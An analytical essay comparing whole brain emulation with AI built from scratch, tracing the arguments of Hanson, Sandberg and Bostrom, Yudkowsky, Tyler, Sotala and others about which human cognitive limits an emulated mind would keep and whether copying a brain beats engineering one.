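# Emulating human minds or building AI free of biological constraints

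## The two routes, and which human limits each one keeps

Whole brain emulation, or emulation for short, is a proposed way of putting a mind into software. Engineers would scan one brain, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model. If the model were detailed enough, it would behave as the original brain would. Writers also call the process uploading and the result an upload or an "em". An emulated person is a human mind run this way. Nobody has yet emulated a person, and the best brain models so far, of worms and flies, reproduce only a few of those animals' behaviors.

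The economist Robin Hanson made an early case for emulation in 1994. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later broke the idea down into a list of engineering problems. Meanwhile, AI has advanced without copying anyone's brain. A faithful copy of a person would get tired and could hold only a handful of things in mind at once, as people do. Programs need not have these limits, which raises the question of why anyone would copy them.

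*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) divides the alternatives to emulation into two kinds. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.) De novo AI is designed and trained without copying any particular brain; today's language models are an example. Brain-inspired AI, also called neuromorphic AI, uses principles from the brain but copies no individual. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings. An emulation would be closer to a mechanical bird, built muscle by muscle.

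The two routes overlap. The artificial neural networks inside language models are a very simplified representation of nerve cells, and Eth places a model of a generic human brain between brain-inspired AI and emulation. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes another intermediate case, the "embodied digital twin", which learns to reproduce a person's behaviour and brain activity at a coarse level without necessarily copying the circuits. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) sets a functional twin of the whole human brain as a twenty-year goal, partly because it might reveal design principles that nobody can yet work out from scratch.

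### Scan, model, run

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron collects inputs from other neurons and fires a brief electrical pulse when their combined effect is strong enough. The pulse acts on further neurons through synapses, junctions that vary in strength and either excite or inhibit the receiving cell. The brain has roughly 170 trillion synapses, according to a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses. Plasticity means the changes in synapses and wiring by which a brain learns and remembers.

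The scan comes first, and with present methods it destroys the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how technicians fix the dead tissue chemically, slice it into sections often just tens of nanometres thick and image each one. Software then traces every neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. The 2026 memo estimates that each synapse takes about 100 bits to specify, so the wiring of one human brain takes around two petabytes (two million gigabytes). Settings for the individual neurons add less than one per cent to that. On this account, most of what distinguishes one person's brain from another's is in the wiring.

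A connectome shows which neurons connect but not how each one responds to the others. To build a working model, researchers have to get those responses from recordings of living brains or infer them from structure. They also need the rules by which the connections change. A neuron's immediate response takes milliseconds, and its physics is well established. Synapses strengthen or weaken briefly over seconds and more lastingly over minutes to hours, and the brain grows new synapses and prunes old ones over days to weeks. According to the memo, less is known about the processes at each longer timescale, and most current models keep the synapses fixed. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form new memories.

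Researchers do not quite agree on whether a brain model without plasticity counts as an emulation. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* sets a minimum that does not include it: nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a diversity of cell types, and activity at the timescale of single pulses. Schons, who led the project, includes plasticity in his own list of what any viable emulation needs. His list is the better one for an emulation meant to stand in for a person.

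Finally, the model needs inputs and somewhere to send its outputs, so engineers would run it with a robotic or simulated body and surroundings. Both could be crude. A virtual office with a basic virtual computer would be enough for most remote work, according to Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*.

An emulation differs from a good imitation in how it produces its behaviour. In Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition, x(t) is the state of a brain at time t. A rule f takes that state and the current inputs I to the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g turns the state into behaviour, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with rules F and G *simulates* the brain if, from a matching start, it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It *emulates* the brain only if F is also the same as f, once the two sets of states are matched up. Real brains are noisy and probably chaotic,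 so no model would track one exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard that only requires the model's errors to stay below the brain's own noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

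Under this definition, a simulation can reach the right output by any means, but an emulation has to reach it the way the brain does. Whatever causes a person's slips and blind spots in the brain will therefore cause them in the copy. The copy keeps the brain's evolved design but does without living tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that below some level of detail the finer workings stop mattering, so that a simple rule for a synapse could stand in for its chemistry. If there is no such level, they accept that emulation is infeasible.

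### Which limits go and which stay

A biological constraint is a limit on human thought that comes from being made of living tissue or from how the brain evolved. These constraints fall into three groups, based on what happens to them in an emulation. Bodily limits disappear, inherited limits carry over, and editable limits carry over but someone might then remove them.

Emulation would remove the most obvious bodily limit, death, because the mind could outlive the body as long as someone kept paying for the computer. An operator could also pause, back up and copy an emulated person. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, compares copying with producing a human worker, which takes two or three decades and, in the United States, costs $216,000 to $252,000 for the first 18 years alone. A digital copy costs only the hardware to run it on. Hanson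 (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that emulated people could afford to archive themselves at least every five minutes of subjective time.

Slowness may be a bodily limit, but this is uncertain. *Less is More* (2025) attributes the low operating frequency of neurons to the brain's limited energy supply, and a data centre has far more energy available. But a computer has to do a lot of computation and move a lot of data to simulate each neuron. Hanson treats a thousand times human speed as typical for his emulated people, while the 2026 memo forecasts up to about five times. Schons reports that the closest thing yet to a model of a whole human brain, a rough one built at Fudan University and run in 2024, ran at 1/120 of real-time speed.

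AI built from scratch never had a body, and developers routinely copy, pause and back up language models. So although leaving the body behind might matter enormously to a person, it is no reason to prefer an emulation to other software.

An emulation would inherit the small working memory of humans. *Less is More* attributes this limit to the brain's energy budget too, but a bigger budget would not remove it, because the limit is now part of the wiring that the emulation copies. Emulations would inherit biases for the same reason. Sotala describes how people faced with a hard question tend to answer an easier one without noticing, and how they may settle on beliefs that are socially useful instead of true. Emulations would also inherit boredom and the brain's way of learning, so an emulated surgeon would have to study and practise like any other, though her employer could then copy her. Hanson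 expects minds to age even without a biological body, growing inflexible as they adapt to particular circumstances, so that after a few centuries of subjective time an emulated worker could no longer compete with younger ones.

Extra computing power alone would run the same mind faster, or run more copies of it, without removing any of these limits. Sotala thinks more parallel hardware could give a digital mind something like a larger working memory, but he counts this as a gain that depends on being able to modify the mind.

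Some inherited limits may also be useful. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that people learn rapidly and are good at breaking problems into parts because their time, computation and communication are limited.

Fatigue is the standard example of a limit that editing could remove, but it can also be avoided without editing. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests saving an emulated worker's state when she is at her best, starting a fresh copy from it for every short job, and deleting the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks of under an hour or so. However, deleting a copy also deletes whatever it learnt, and the workers have to be willing to be deleted. The alternative is to alter the emulated brain so that it no longer tires, for instance by mimicking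 the effects of a drug or surgery.

Which human limits can be edited out of an emulation depends on how much the editors know. Fatigue looks easier to edit than most because sleep and stimulants already change it in living people, so editors could imitate their effects. Boredom might be editable in the same way, but nobody knows a comparable way to double a person's working memory.

De novo AI has less need for such repairs. Sotala wrote in 2012 that an upload might edit out its boredom and biases, while an AGI might never have them. But a language model trained on human writing can pick up human errors from the text, though not human fatigue.

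### What an edit puts at risk

An accurate copy of a human mind keeps its inherited limits. An altered copy may shed some of them and so improve on the original, but it gives up some of the assurance that came with copying. The original brain worked and was a particular person, though that is little guarantee that an edited version will work or be the same person.

It is uncertain how much assurance is lost. Shulman expects most experimental alterations to leave emulations cognitively impaired or mentally ill, and a minority to improve them. Hanson, though otherwise optimistic about emulated workers, allows for only a limited set of useful tweaks. Eth is less worried, at least about minor mistakes in building an emulation, because brains are resilient to small disturbances.

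The evidence in the 2026 memo suggests that both attitudes could be right, but about different parts of how the brain works. Patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak, so moment-to-moment signalling seems robust. But changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects cognitive style, and common antidepressants alter emotional processing, so the rules by which synapses change look much more delicate. An emulation that got these rules slightly wrong might resemble the original person after years on a drug, recognisable but with a different temperament. If so, the most tempting edits, to tiredness, motivation and learning, would alter the delicate part.

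Experimenters could test an edit on thousands of copies and keep only those that improved, although a slow change of character is harder to catch than a drop in test scores. Sotala concludes that, apart from faster hardware and copying, nearly every advantage of a digital mind depends on how easy it is to modify. He expects uploads to be harder to modify than an AGI designed to be modified, especially if neuroscientists do not fully understand the brain when uploading arrives. This is awkward for emulation, because much of its appeal since Hanson's 1994 essay has been that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it.

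### Three aims

Whether an edit is worth the risk depends on what the emulation is for, and here the literature tends to run several things together. *Everything and More*, a philosophy paper, opens by noting that people have proposed emulation as the most promising way to human-level AI and superintelligence, and even as a way to immortality. At least three aims need keeping apart: getting intelligence, preserving a person, and getting a mind with human values. (Neuroscientists have another, which is to study the brain. They want its limits in the model, so for them the puzzle does not arise.)

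Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success for emulation shows how much these aims can differ. The lowest level is a parts list of the brain. A higher level is an emulation with the full range of normal human behaviour and learning, and above that is one recognisable as a particular individual. The top of the scale splits into three: filling a social role such as a job, having conscious experience, and being the same person who was scanned. Sandberg and Bostrom do not assume that an emulation that achieves one of these three also achieves the others.

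Someone who only wants intelligence could use an emulation of a generic human brain. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, since researchers will have to pool data from many individuals. For this purpose, inherited human limits are a drawback unless they turn out to help, edits to the emulation are welcome if they work, and emulation has to compete with AI built from scratch on performance and price.

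Most of that reverses when the goal is to preserve a person. Her habits of thought, including the bad ones, are part of what she wants to keep, and de novo AI is not an alternative because it preserves nobody. The difficulties also differ. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) divides the question "will I survive?" into whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be the same person. He thinks a copy with the brain's causal organisation would very probably be conscious, but he is unsure whether it would be the same person. If the scan leaves the original alive, there are two people with one past, and it is natural to say that the biological one is still the original person. It is hard to see why destroying him should turn the copy into him. That objection could defeat the purpose of uploading for someone hoping to live on as software, but an employer looking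 for a capable worker could ignore it.

Eth argues that an emulation would start out with compassion and other human values, to the extent that the scanned person held them, whereas the builders of de novo AI have to find a way to put such values in. Preserving these values requires fidelity in whatever parts of the brain carry character, but not record performance or strict identity with the scanned person. Any edit, even one that raises performance, risks changing the values. A generic brain may not be suitable either, because no single upbringing has shaped its synapses. Schons became interested in emulation mainly because he hoped it would make advanced AI safer. He writes that he is now less certain it would, given how fast AI is developing, and he argues for emulating a human brain mostly because of what scientists could learn from it.

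## 1994 to 2011: the argument that a brain can be copied without being understood

Hanson (1994) argued in *If Uploads Come First* that engineers could move a human mind into a computer the way programmers port software. To move a program to a different kind of computer, programmers can rewrite it from scratch, which requires knowing how it works. They can also port it by translating the existing code more or less line by line, which requires understanding the language of the code but not the program itself. Building AI from scratch would be like rewriting the program.

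### Porting a brain

The argument begins with Hanson's guess that designing something comparable to the human brain, one of the most complex systems known, might be among the hardest design tasks people ever attempt. He based this guess on nine years of AI research and added that many AI researchers disagreed.

Computers were improving steadily, so Hanson expected machines with roughly the brain's computing power to arrive well before anyone could program them to be as intelligent as a person. Software improves too, but it can lag decades behind hardware. Programmers in 1994 could get far more out of a thirty-year-old computer than its first users had. Hanson suspected that the hardware of 1994 might already be good enough for a slow AI that had little to do with the physical world, such as a contract lawyer, although nobody knew how to program one.

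Hanson thought neuroscientists might make progress on a smaller problem while the software problem stayed unsolved. They might identify small units of the brain, which could be synapses, whole cells or clusters of cells, each with a limited range of internal states and a limited number of ways to affect other units. They would need a "good enough" model of how a unit's state changes when others act on it. Such a model might be hard to find, but Hanson had two reasons for thinking it exists. Ordinary physics and biochemistry are local, so a unit responds only to its immediate surroundings. Brains are also stable when disturbed slightly, so they should tolerate small errors in a model. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that non-local effects of quantum gravity might matter in the brain, but Hanson found this extremely unlikely.

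The last step is to take a real brain apart and record every unit. In symbols, which Hanson does not use, the state of unit *i* changes according to

s_i(t+1) = f_k(s_i(t), signals from the units connected to *i*)

where *k* is the type of unit. Neuroscientists have to work out one rule f_k for each type. The scan supplies everything else, namely the type of each unit, its current state and its connections. Together these local rules amount to the overall rule that takes the whole brain from one moment to the next. Nobody has to write that overall rule down, or know why it produces thought.

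So Hanson's approach does not require anyone to understand how memory, language or planning work. Mistakes in the local rules would be serious, though, because the computer would repeat each one in every unit of that type. Hanson expected that models that were not quite good enough would mostly go mad or attempt suicide, for instance because their makers had got the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong.

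All of this depended on AI being hard. Hanson expected investors to pay for uploads because, without human-level AI, uploads would be productive workers. He said the era of uploads would end when either human-level AI became available at a competitive hardware cost or people learned enough about the brain's organisation to alter it substantially.

Hanson was offering a way to get human-level software at a time when nobody could write any, so he did not need to claim that a copied brain was a better design than an engineered one. The copy would also have human limits.

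### A body seven millimetres tall

Hanson worked through an example to show how strange an upload's life could be. He assumed that running a brain model at normal human speed takes 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory. He based the computer on designs from *Nanosystems*, a 1992 book by the engineer Eric Drexler. These "nanomechanical" computers, which nobody has built, would calculate with moving parts the size of molecules.

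On these assumptions, a human-shaped body about 7 mm tall could fit the computer that runs its mind inside its head. Its mind and movements would both be about 260 times faster than a person's, and the computer would use about 16 watts.

A mind running 260 times faster than a human one would feel comfortable in a body 7 mm tall, which is about 1/260 the height of a 1.8-metre person. Hanson (2012), in the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, explained why size and speed should match. People take at least about a tenth of a second to react, and their body parts cannot move back and forth more than about ten times a second, so human minds and bodies suit each other. Smaller limbs can move back and forth faster, so a mind running 16 times faster than a human one would feel comfortable in a body 16 times shorter.

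Hanson based the 16-watt figure on Drexler's hardware. A mind running at 260 times human speed needs 2.6 × 10^17 instructions per second, so he was assuming about 1.6 × 10^16 instructions per second per watt. At human speed, the same hardware would need about 0.06 watts, compared with about 20 watts for a living brain.

Heat would be a problem, however. A human brain has a volume of about 1,300 cubic centimetres. Shrunk 260 times in every direction, it would occupy less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre and still have to shed all 16 watts. Hanson wrote that these uploads would glow in air like Tinkerbell, or might live underwater to keep cool. He thought billions of them could live and work in one high-rise, given enough power and cooling. One billion would need 16 gigawatts, roughly the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors.

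All these numbers depend on the 10^15 instructions per second, which Hanson simply assumed. If a brain model needs a thousand times more, the tiny head has to shed 16 kilowatts of heat. His memory figure of 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes, also looks low, since the 2026 memo's estimate for the wiring of one brain is about sixteen times that.

This hardware would make an upload think faster but would not otherwise change how it thinks, so the 7 mm person would make the same mistakes as the person who was scanned, in less time.

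### The 2008 roadmap and its appeal to forecasters

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom replaced Hanson's single figure with a range. They listed eleven levels of detail at which someone might model a brain, from whole regions treated as functional modules down to the quantum behaviour of molecules, and thought the right level was probably somewhere in between. The table gives the three most likely candidates, with the computing power each would need for a human brain in real time, measured in arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s).

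| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | when each neuron fires and how strong its synapses are | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | voltages and currents in the different parts of each neuron | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | the voltages and currents, plus concentrations of chemicals | 10^25 |

Even the cheapest of these is a thousand times more demanding than Hanson's assumption in 1994.

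The roadmap also had milestones. Researchers would first collect pieces of tissue whose behaviour they knew and check their scans and models against these. They would establish what level of detail was enough, simulate a complete cell and build a simulated body. Then they would emulate whole animals in order of difficulty, from the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, through insects and mice to people.

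Because hardware was improving exponentially, the wide range from 10^18 to 10^25 was much less of a problem for a forecaster than it may seem. A factor of ten million is about 23 doublings. In his 2012 talk Hanson spoke of computers getting twice as good every two years, and at that rate 23 doublings take 46 years. Someone who misjudged the necessary level of detail by a factor of ten million would therefore be wrong about when the hardware would be ready by less than half a century. For AI built from scratch, nobody in 2008 could say what the steps were or how long each would take.

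The talk reduced emulation to three requirements: fast computers, fine-grained scanners and good models of every type of brain cell. The price of computing had a long track record, and people could at least measure the speed and resolution of scanners. Forecasters still value this sort of evidence. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count trends in computing power among the inputs with real predictive value, because they follow from the economics of hardware. But forecasters now apply those trends to AI built from scratch, and models based on them put AGI in the 2030s. Emulation is therefore no longer the only route to machine intelligence with measurable steps.

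I think the case from measurable steps had two weaknesses even at the time. The first was that cell models had no trend to extrapolate. Hanson said as much in a 2011 debate, when he considered which of the three requirements might be met last. If it was scanning, people would see the moment coming, and a big consortium could form to pay for the final scan. If it was modelling, the timing would be much harder to predict.

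The other weakness is that the measurable steps, though useful to forecasters, do not earn back their cost. Hanson described emulation as having a sharp threshold, where a model that is almost right does not work at all and one that is right works as well as a person. He had written in 2008 that few investments are allowed to lose money for a decade, so most emulation projects would fail. He still expected dozens of groups to try once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Tim Tyler was less hopeful in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, arguing that a technology that doesn't work has no applications and so attracts little funding. AI has attracted funding more easily because customers will pay for a language model that does only part of a person's job.

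### Which would come first

Hanson argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about which kind of machine intelligence would come first. Hanson guessed that it would be emulation, and Yudkowsky thought it would be AI written by programmers. Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts from late 2008 and the transcript of their 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street.

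Hanson called this a modest disagreement. He and Yudkowsky disagreed much more about whether a single AI might go very suddenly from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

Hanson relied mostly on other people's evidence to argue that emulation would come first. Trend projections suggested that emulation would take two to six decades. Most older AI researchers thought that success by direct programming was many decades away, and he accepted their opinion at face value. Yudkowsky did not trust this kind of reasoning and would not commit to even a decade.

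They also disagreed about what makes a brain intelligent, which seems to me the crux. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was mainly a matter of design. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes, but he took at least 90% of that to be junk, and only some of the rest concerns the brain. He told the Jane Street audience that the brain was simpler than the Windows Vista operating system, and that AI researchers probably needed about ten more insights on the scale of Judea Pearl's work on causality.

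Hanson thought that most of the brain's power came from its content, the huge number of particular things a person has learnt. He compared the brain to New York, which is a great city because of the people and businesses in it. Few of them would move to an empty desert for a better street plan. A machine that started with nothing would be far behind people unless it could acquire what they had learnt, and he thought emulation was the most likely way to do that.

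Yudkowsky argued that a few good ideas would make it unnecessary to copy a human brain, which he considered too badly designed to be worth imitating. Hanson thought even an excellent design would take decades to fill with knowledge, whereas a scan would provide a mind that already had it.

Carl Shulman questioned how much it would matter whether emulations or AI came first. He asked Hanson to imagine being an emulated AI researcher who could study for a hundred subjective years in eight hours, then split into a million copies working at a thousand times human speed. Within a month, the copies would do about 80 million years' worth of human work. Shulman doubted that they would still be unable to build an AI from scratch. When people say that AI is hard, they generally mean hard for human researchers working at human speed. Even if Hanson was right that emulations would come first, AI might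 follow soon after.

Shulman also sketched a small model of emulated researchers improving their own software. Let *s* be the number of researcher-years that have gone into better emulations so far, *h* the amount of hardware a project has, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. The emulations do the research, so knowledge grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s)

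The pace of growth depends on how fast *e* rises with *s*. If the two rise in proportion, knowledge doubles at regular intervals. If *e* rises more slowly than *s*, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if it rises faster, each takes less time. Ten times the hardware makes growth ten times as fast, so a project that got hold of a country's data centres could speed up abruptly.

Nobody knows how *e* depends on *s*, so we cannot use the model to predict whether any of this would happen. Hanson replied that Shulman was confusing wealth with an advantage in research, since rival groups could invest too. That may be a fair point about which project would win, but it does not bear on whether emulations would soon produce AI of other kinds. Hanson's 1994 paper is consistent with a short era of uploads, because he said only that it might feel long to those living through it at high speed.

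In 2023, a reviewer of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky sided with Yudkowsky on whether AI or emulation would come first, because AI had come a long way while emulation looked as distant as it had in 2008. The reviewer considered this a small win, since both men had allowed for a very wide range of dates. The reviewer favoured Hanson on what would drive progress in AI. Yudkowsky had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a human one, given the right program, whereas Hanson had credited AI's successes mostly to cheaper hardware that ran old methods with more computation. Some commenters thought this too generous to Hanson, because he had admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed in facts about the world by hand, while modern systems learn from data using fairly simple designs.

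I think Hanson was right about hardware in 1994 and about content in 2011, but that his forecast was still wrong. The fastest supercomputer passed 10^15 operations per second in 2008, well before anyone had software that could do a wide range of human work. Hanson also correctly saw that machines would need a way to get at what people know. Language models did get much of their ability from that knowledge, but they got it from text, which people had been using to record what they know for several thousand years. Yudkowsky came closer on this point, since he expected an AI to download what it needed from the internet, though he thought the key design insights would have to come first.

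The condition that Hanson attached to his argument has not held. Building AI may well have been hard, but copying a brain was harder. This removes the original commercial reason for porting a brain, but it does not settle whether anyone could port one.

### Does a brain port like a program?

Tyler disputes the comparison between emulating a brain and emulating a computer. Programmers emulate an old computer when the programs that run on it are more complicated than the computer is, so a small piece of work makes a large library of software usable again. If the emulator were the complicated part, nobody would bother. Tyler thinks it would be the complicated part for a brain, because a brain's large-scale structure mostly organises itself as small parts interact with each other and with the environment. On his view, most of the complexity is therefore in the small parts and the environment,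 and an emulator would have to reproduce the small parts. He adds that a brain has no natural boundary between program and machine.

The best reply to Tyler's point about complexity uses Yudkowsky's figure of 750 megabytes for the genome, though to support a different conclusion. Whatever a person inherits about how neurons and synapses work has to fit into that space, along with the instructions for the rest of the body. The wiring of one adult brain, at the 2026 memo's figure of two petabytes, takes more than two million times as much. Engineers would have to write the rules for the parts into the emulator, but they would copy the wiring from the scan. If these figures are roughly right, most of the complexity is in what they copy, as it is with ordinary software. They also wouldn't have to imitate the way a brain organises itself during childhood, because they would scan an adult brain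 in which that has already happened.

This comparison probably makes the case for emulation look somewhat stronger than it is. A genome can be short because it leaves so much to chemistry, and modellers would have to spell out the results of that chemistry. Much of the wiring may also be accidental detail that makes no difference to the person. But the rules could be a thousand times larger than the genome and still be tiny compared with the scan.

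An emulation copies program and machine together, so the missing boundary between them matters less than it seems. A synapse stores what someone has learnt and also does part of the computing, and a model of the synapse can do both. In Hanson's argument, modellers have to separate the details that affect behaviour from those that do not, but they do not have to separate the mind from the brain.

Tyler's objection is stronger for learning. Someone porting a program can rely on the old computer staying the same while the program runs, but a brain physically changes as it learns. The rules for each unit therefore have to include plasticity, which scientists understand much less well than neural firing. To emulate a brain for more than a few minutes, engineers would need to know much more biology than the word "porting" suggests.

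Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, worries instead about how much computing power emulation would need. He says that today's fastest computer could not run even *Pong*, the 1972 table-tennis arcade game, in real time by simulating a computer chip transistor by transistor. Anyone who understands the game can write a version that runs on almost any computer. He concludes that emulation without understanding is totally impractical, and that understanding the logic of the algorithm is what matters.

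*Pong* supports the other side better than it first appears to. The original machine had no microprocessor or stored program. Its designer wired the game directly into the circuits, so it had no more of a boundary between hardware and software than a brain does. Yet an engineer can simulate it by treating each logic gate, a small group of transistors, as a switch that is either on or off, and copying the wiring between the gates. This takes far less computation than calculating the voltages inside each transistor, and the engineer need not know that the circuit plays table tennis. Hanson proposed something very close to this for the brain, with his small units in place of the gates.

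Byrnes's example shows how much computation a simulation can take when its level of detail is too fine. That is a serious problem for emulation, because the candidate levels in the 2008 roadmap differ by a factor of ten million in the computation they require. But the example does not show that every level coarse enough to be practical requires understanding the whole system.

In the 2008 exchange, Hanson expected engineers who did not understand the brain to find a less computationally demanding level of emulation by trial and error. The first emulations would be far more detailed than necessary, and their makers would then simplify them in many different ways, checking each time that the emulated person stayed sane. He thought they would easily reduce the computation required by several orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky did not believe it. He replied that making a "whole-bird emulation" thousands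 of times more efficient without knowing how birds fly was a much stronger claim than building one. He added that anyone who could do this to an upload without driving it insane could also make it smarter.

Experience with neural networks since then gives Hanson some support. In distillation, developers train a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one, often saving a lot of computation without understanding how either network works. The small network is usually about as capable as the large one or somewhat less, which suggests that reducing the computation a mind needs and making it smarter are different skills. But a developer can test a distilled network on millions of examples in an afternoon, while someone simplifying an emulated person would also have to check whether she was still herself after a year.

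Trial and error may not overcome one difference between chips and brains. Chip designers ensure that only a transistor's "on" and "off" states affect the result, so an engineer can safely ignore everything else it does. Nothing in evolution required the brain's levels to be kept separate in this way, and the brain may rely on many small chemical side effects. Hanson's argument needs a level at which the details stop mattering, and he had good general reasons to expect one. If that level turns out to be closer to the chemistry than to the firing of neurons, Byrnes will have been right about the cost, even though nobody had to understand the algorithm.

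## From about 2010: the objection that copying a brain handicaps the machine

Tim Tyler thought that even if engineers managed to port a brain, a human mind running on a computer would be a poor thing to have. He also disputes the comparison with software emulators in his essay, which is undated. Its references include the 2008 roadmap, and he was linking to the essay in online arguments by about 2010, so he must have written it around then.

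He calls the brain an extremely poor quality component, as hard to maintain as anything else produced by mutation and natural selection. He complains that its neurons are wired together much as telephones would be if every pair of callers needed its own cable, a design a telephone engineer would find ridiculous. This fault would matter less in an emulation, because the signals would travel over a computer's shared network, as internet calls do. But the emulation would keep the pattern of which neurons signal to which, and engineers could not redesign that pattern and still call the result a copy.

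### Birds, submarines and fire

Tyler argues mostly from what engineers have done in other fields. They did not learn to fly by scanning birds, and jets and helicopters look little like birds. Submarines do not closely resemble fish, the Hoover Dam is not a scan of a beaver dam, and a water filter is not a scanned kidney. He concludes that it would be very strange if machine intelligence turned out much like human intelligence. He expects few people to bother with emulation once engineers have another way to build machine intelligence, just as few bother with aeroplanes that flap their wings.

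These examples show that engineers can often achieve what nature does without copying how nature does it, but they do not show that the engineered version always arrives before the copy. The history of flight suggests what it takes for the engineered version to arrive first.

By 1903 the Wright brothers could calculate the lift of a wing. In modern notation the formula is

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wing and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The brothers measured lift for dozens of small wings in a home-made wind tunnel. (A full theory of why wings produce lift came together only around then and in the years after.) Feathers and flapping do not appear in the formula, so the brothers knew they could leave them out. They also had a measure of success that anybody on the beach could check. Their first powered flight lasted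 twelve seconds and covered 37 metres.

Nobody in 2010 had an equivalent for intelligence. Sotala used a definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed in 2007, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The definition is reasonable, but measuring anything with it requires deciding which goals and environments count. Hutter had also described an ideal agent, AIXI, in mathematical detail. Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, pointed out in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that running AIXI would take a physically impossible amount of computing power. Engineers therefore had no formula for working out which parts of a brain a machine could do without, as aircraft do without feathers.

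In online arguments, though not in the essay, Tyler proposed that data compression was to brains what lift is to wings. A program that compresses a stream of data well must have found patterns in it, and it can use those patterns to predict what comes next. His critics replied that a perfect compressor is impossible to compute, and that practical ones only exploited regularities their programmers had thought of. That reply was fair in 2010, but developers now train language models to predict the next piece of text, and the score they try to lower is in effect the number of bits the model would need to store that text. AI researchers therefore have a plain measure of progress, but still no theory of which features of a mind matter.

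Tyler's list also leaves out cases in which people succeeded by copying or using nature's solution. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom contrasts flight with fire, which people first mastered by copying the fires they found. Drug companies still get penicillin by growing mould in tanks, and they make insulin with a copy of the human gene. In each case, it was easier to adopt nature's solution than to design a replacement. Bostrom thought it was undecided whether machine intelligence would be developed like flight, without closely copying nature, or like fire, by copying it.

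The history of aircraft is irrelevant to someone who hopes to survive as an emulation, because she wants the copy of her brain for its own sake.

Emulation, however, had little support among leading AI researchers as a route to intelligence. Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked several groups which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them choose more than one. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online study guide to Bostrom's book, none of the respondents from the hundred most-cited authors in AI chose emulation, while 46% of those from conferences on artificial general intelligence did. People who have made their names by engineering AI may be inclined to favor engineering, but they could have chosen emulation as well.

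### A human-sized product

Tyler also doubted that anyone would pay for an emulation. He thought the organisations best placed to develop intelligent machines were search-engine companies, hedge funds and the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency. They typically want something enormous with superhuman abilities, rather than a human-sized agent. A brain scan would give them a controller for a biological body, and they would then have to provide that body, real or simulated.

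He expected the first powerful machine intelligences to make up for human weaknesses, because there is an advantage in not competing with people directly. He adds that people like to own their machines, and that nobody will buy a toilet-cleaning robot that wants to emigrate to Australia and become a TV star.

Tyler was right about the search companies, since Google became one of the leading developers of AI. He was also right that a buyer might prefer superhuman breadth, and no employee has read as much as a language model. His point about competition has held up less well, because many employers will pay for software that does what they would otherwise pay a person to do, which was the commercial case for emulation.

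Human-sized minds could also work together. A hedge fund could run a thousand copies of its best analyst. Whether those copies would amount to the enormous system that Tyler's buyers want depends on how well the work can be divided and which advantages of software a copied person would have.

### Which advantages a copied person gets

Sotala's 2012 survey groups the advantages of digital minds under hardware, self-improvement and co-operation, and also lists human handicaps that a digital mind might escape. He did not assess every item separately for emulations, but his descriptions mostly make clear which ones would apply to an emulated person.

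| Advantage | What an emulated person gets without alteration |
|---|---|
| **Hardware** | |
| Faster thought | All of it, if the computer can run the model that fast |
| More parallel power and memory | Part: more copies, but not a larger mind |
| **Self-improvement** | |
| Better algorithms | Part: cheaper ways of computing the brain's rules, but not better rules |
| New mental modules | None |
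| Adjustable motivation | Part: she can restart rested, but still gets bored |
| **Co-operation** | |
| Copying | All of it |
| Perfect co-operation | Part: copies start with the same values, but each has interests of her own |
| Better communication | Part: copies understand one another well, but still have to talk |
| Sharing skills | Part: an employer can copy a skilled worker, but not move one skill to another worker |
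| **Escape from human handicaps** | |
| Biases from mental shortcuts | Part: more time to check an intuition, but the same intuitions |
| Treating every mind as human | None |
| Believing what is socially useful | None |

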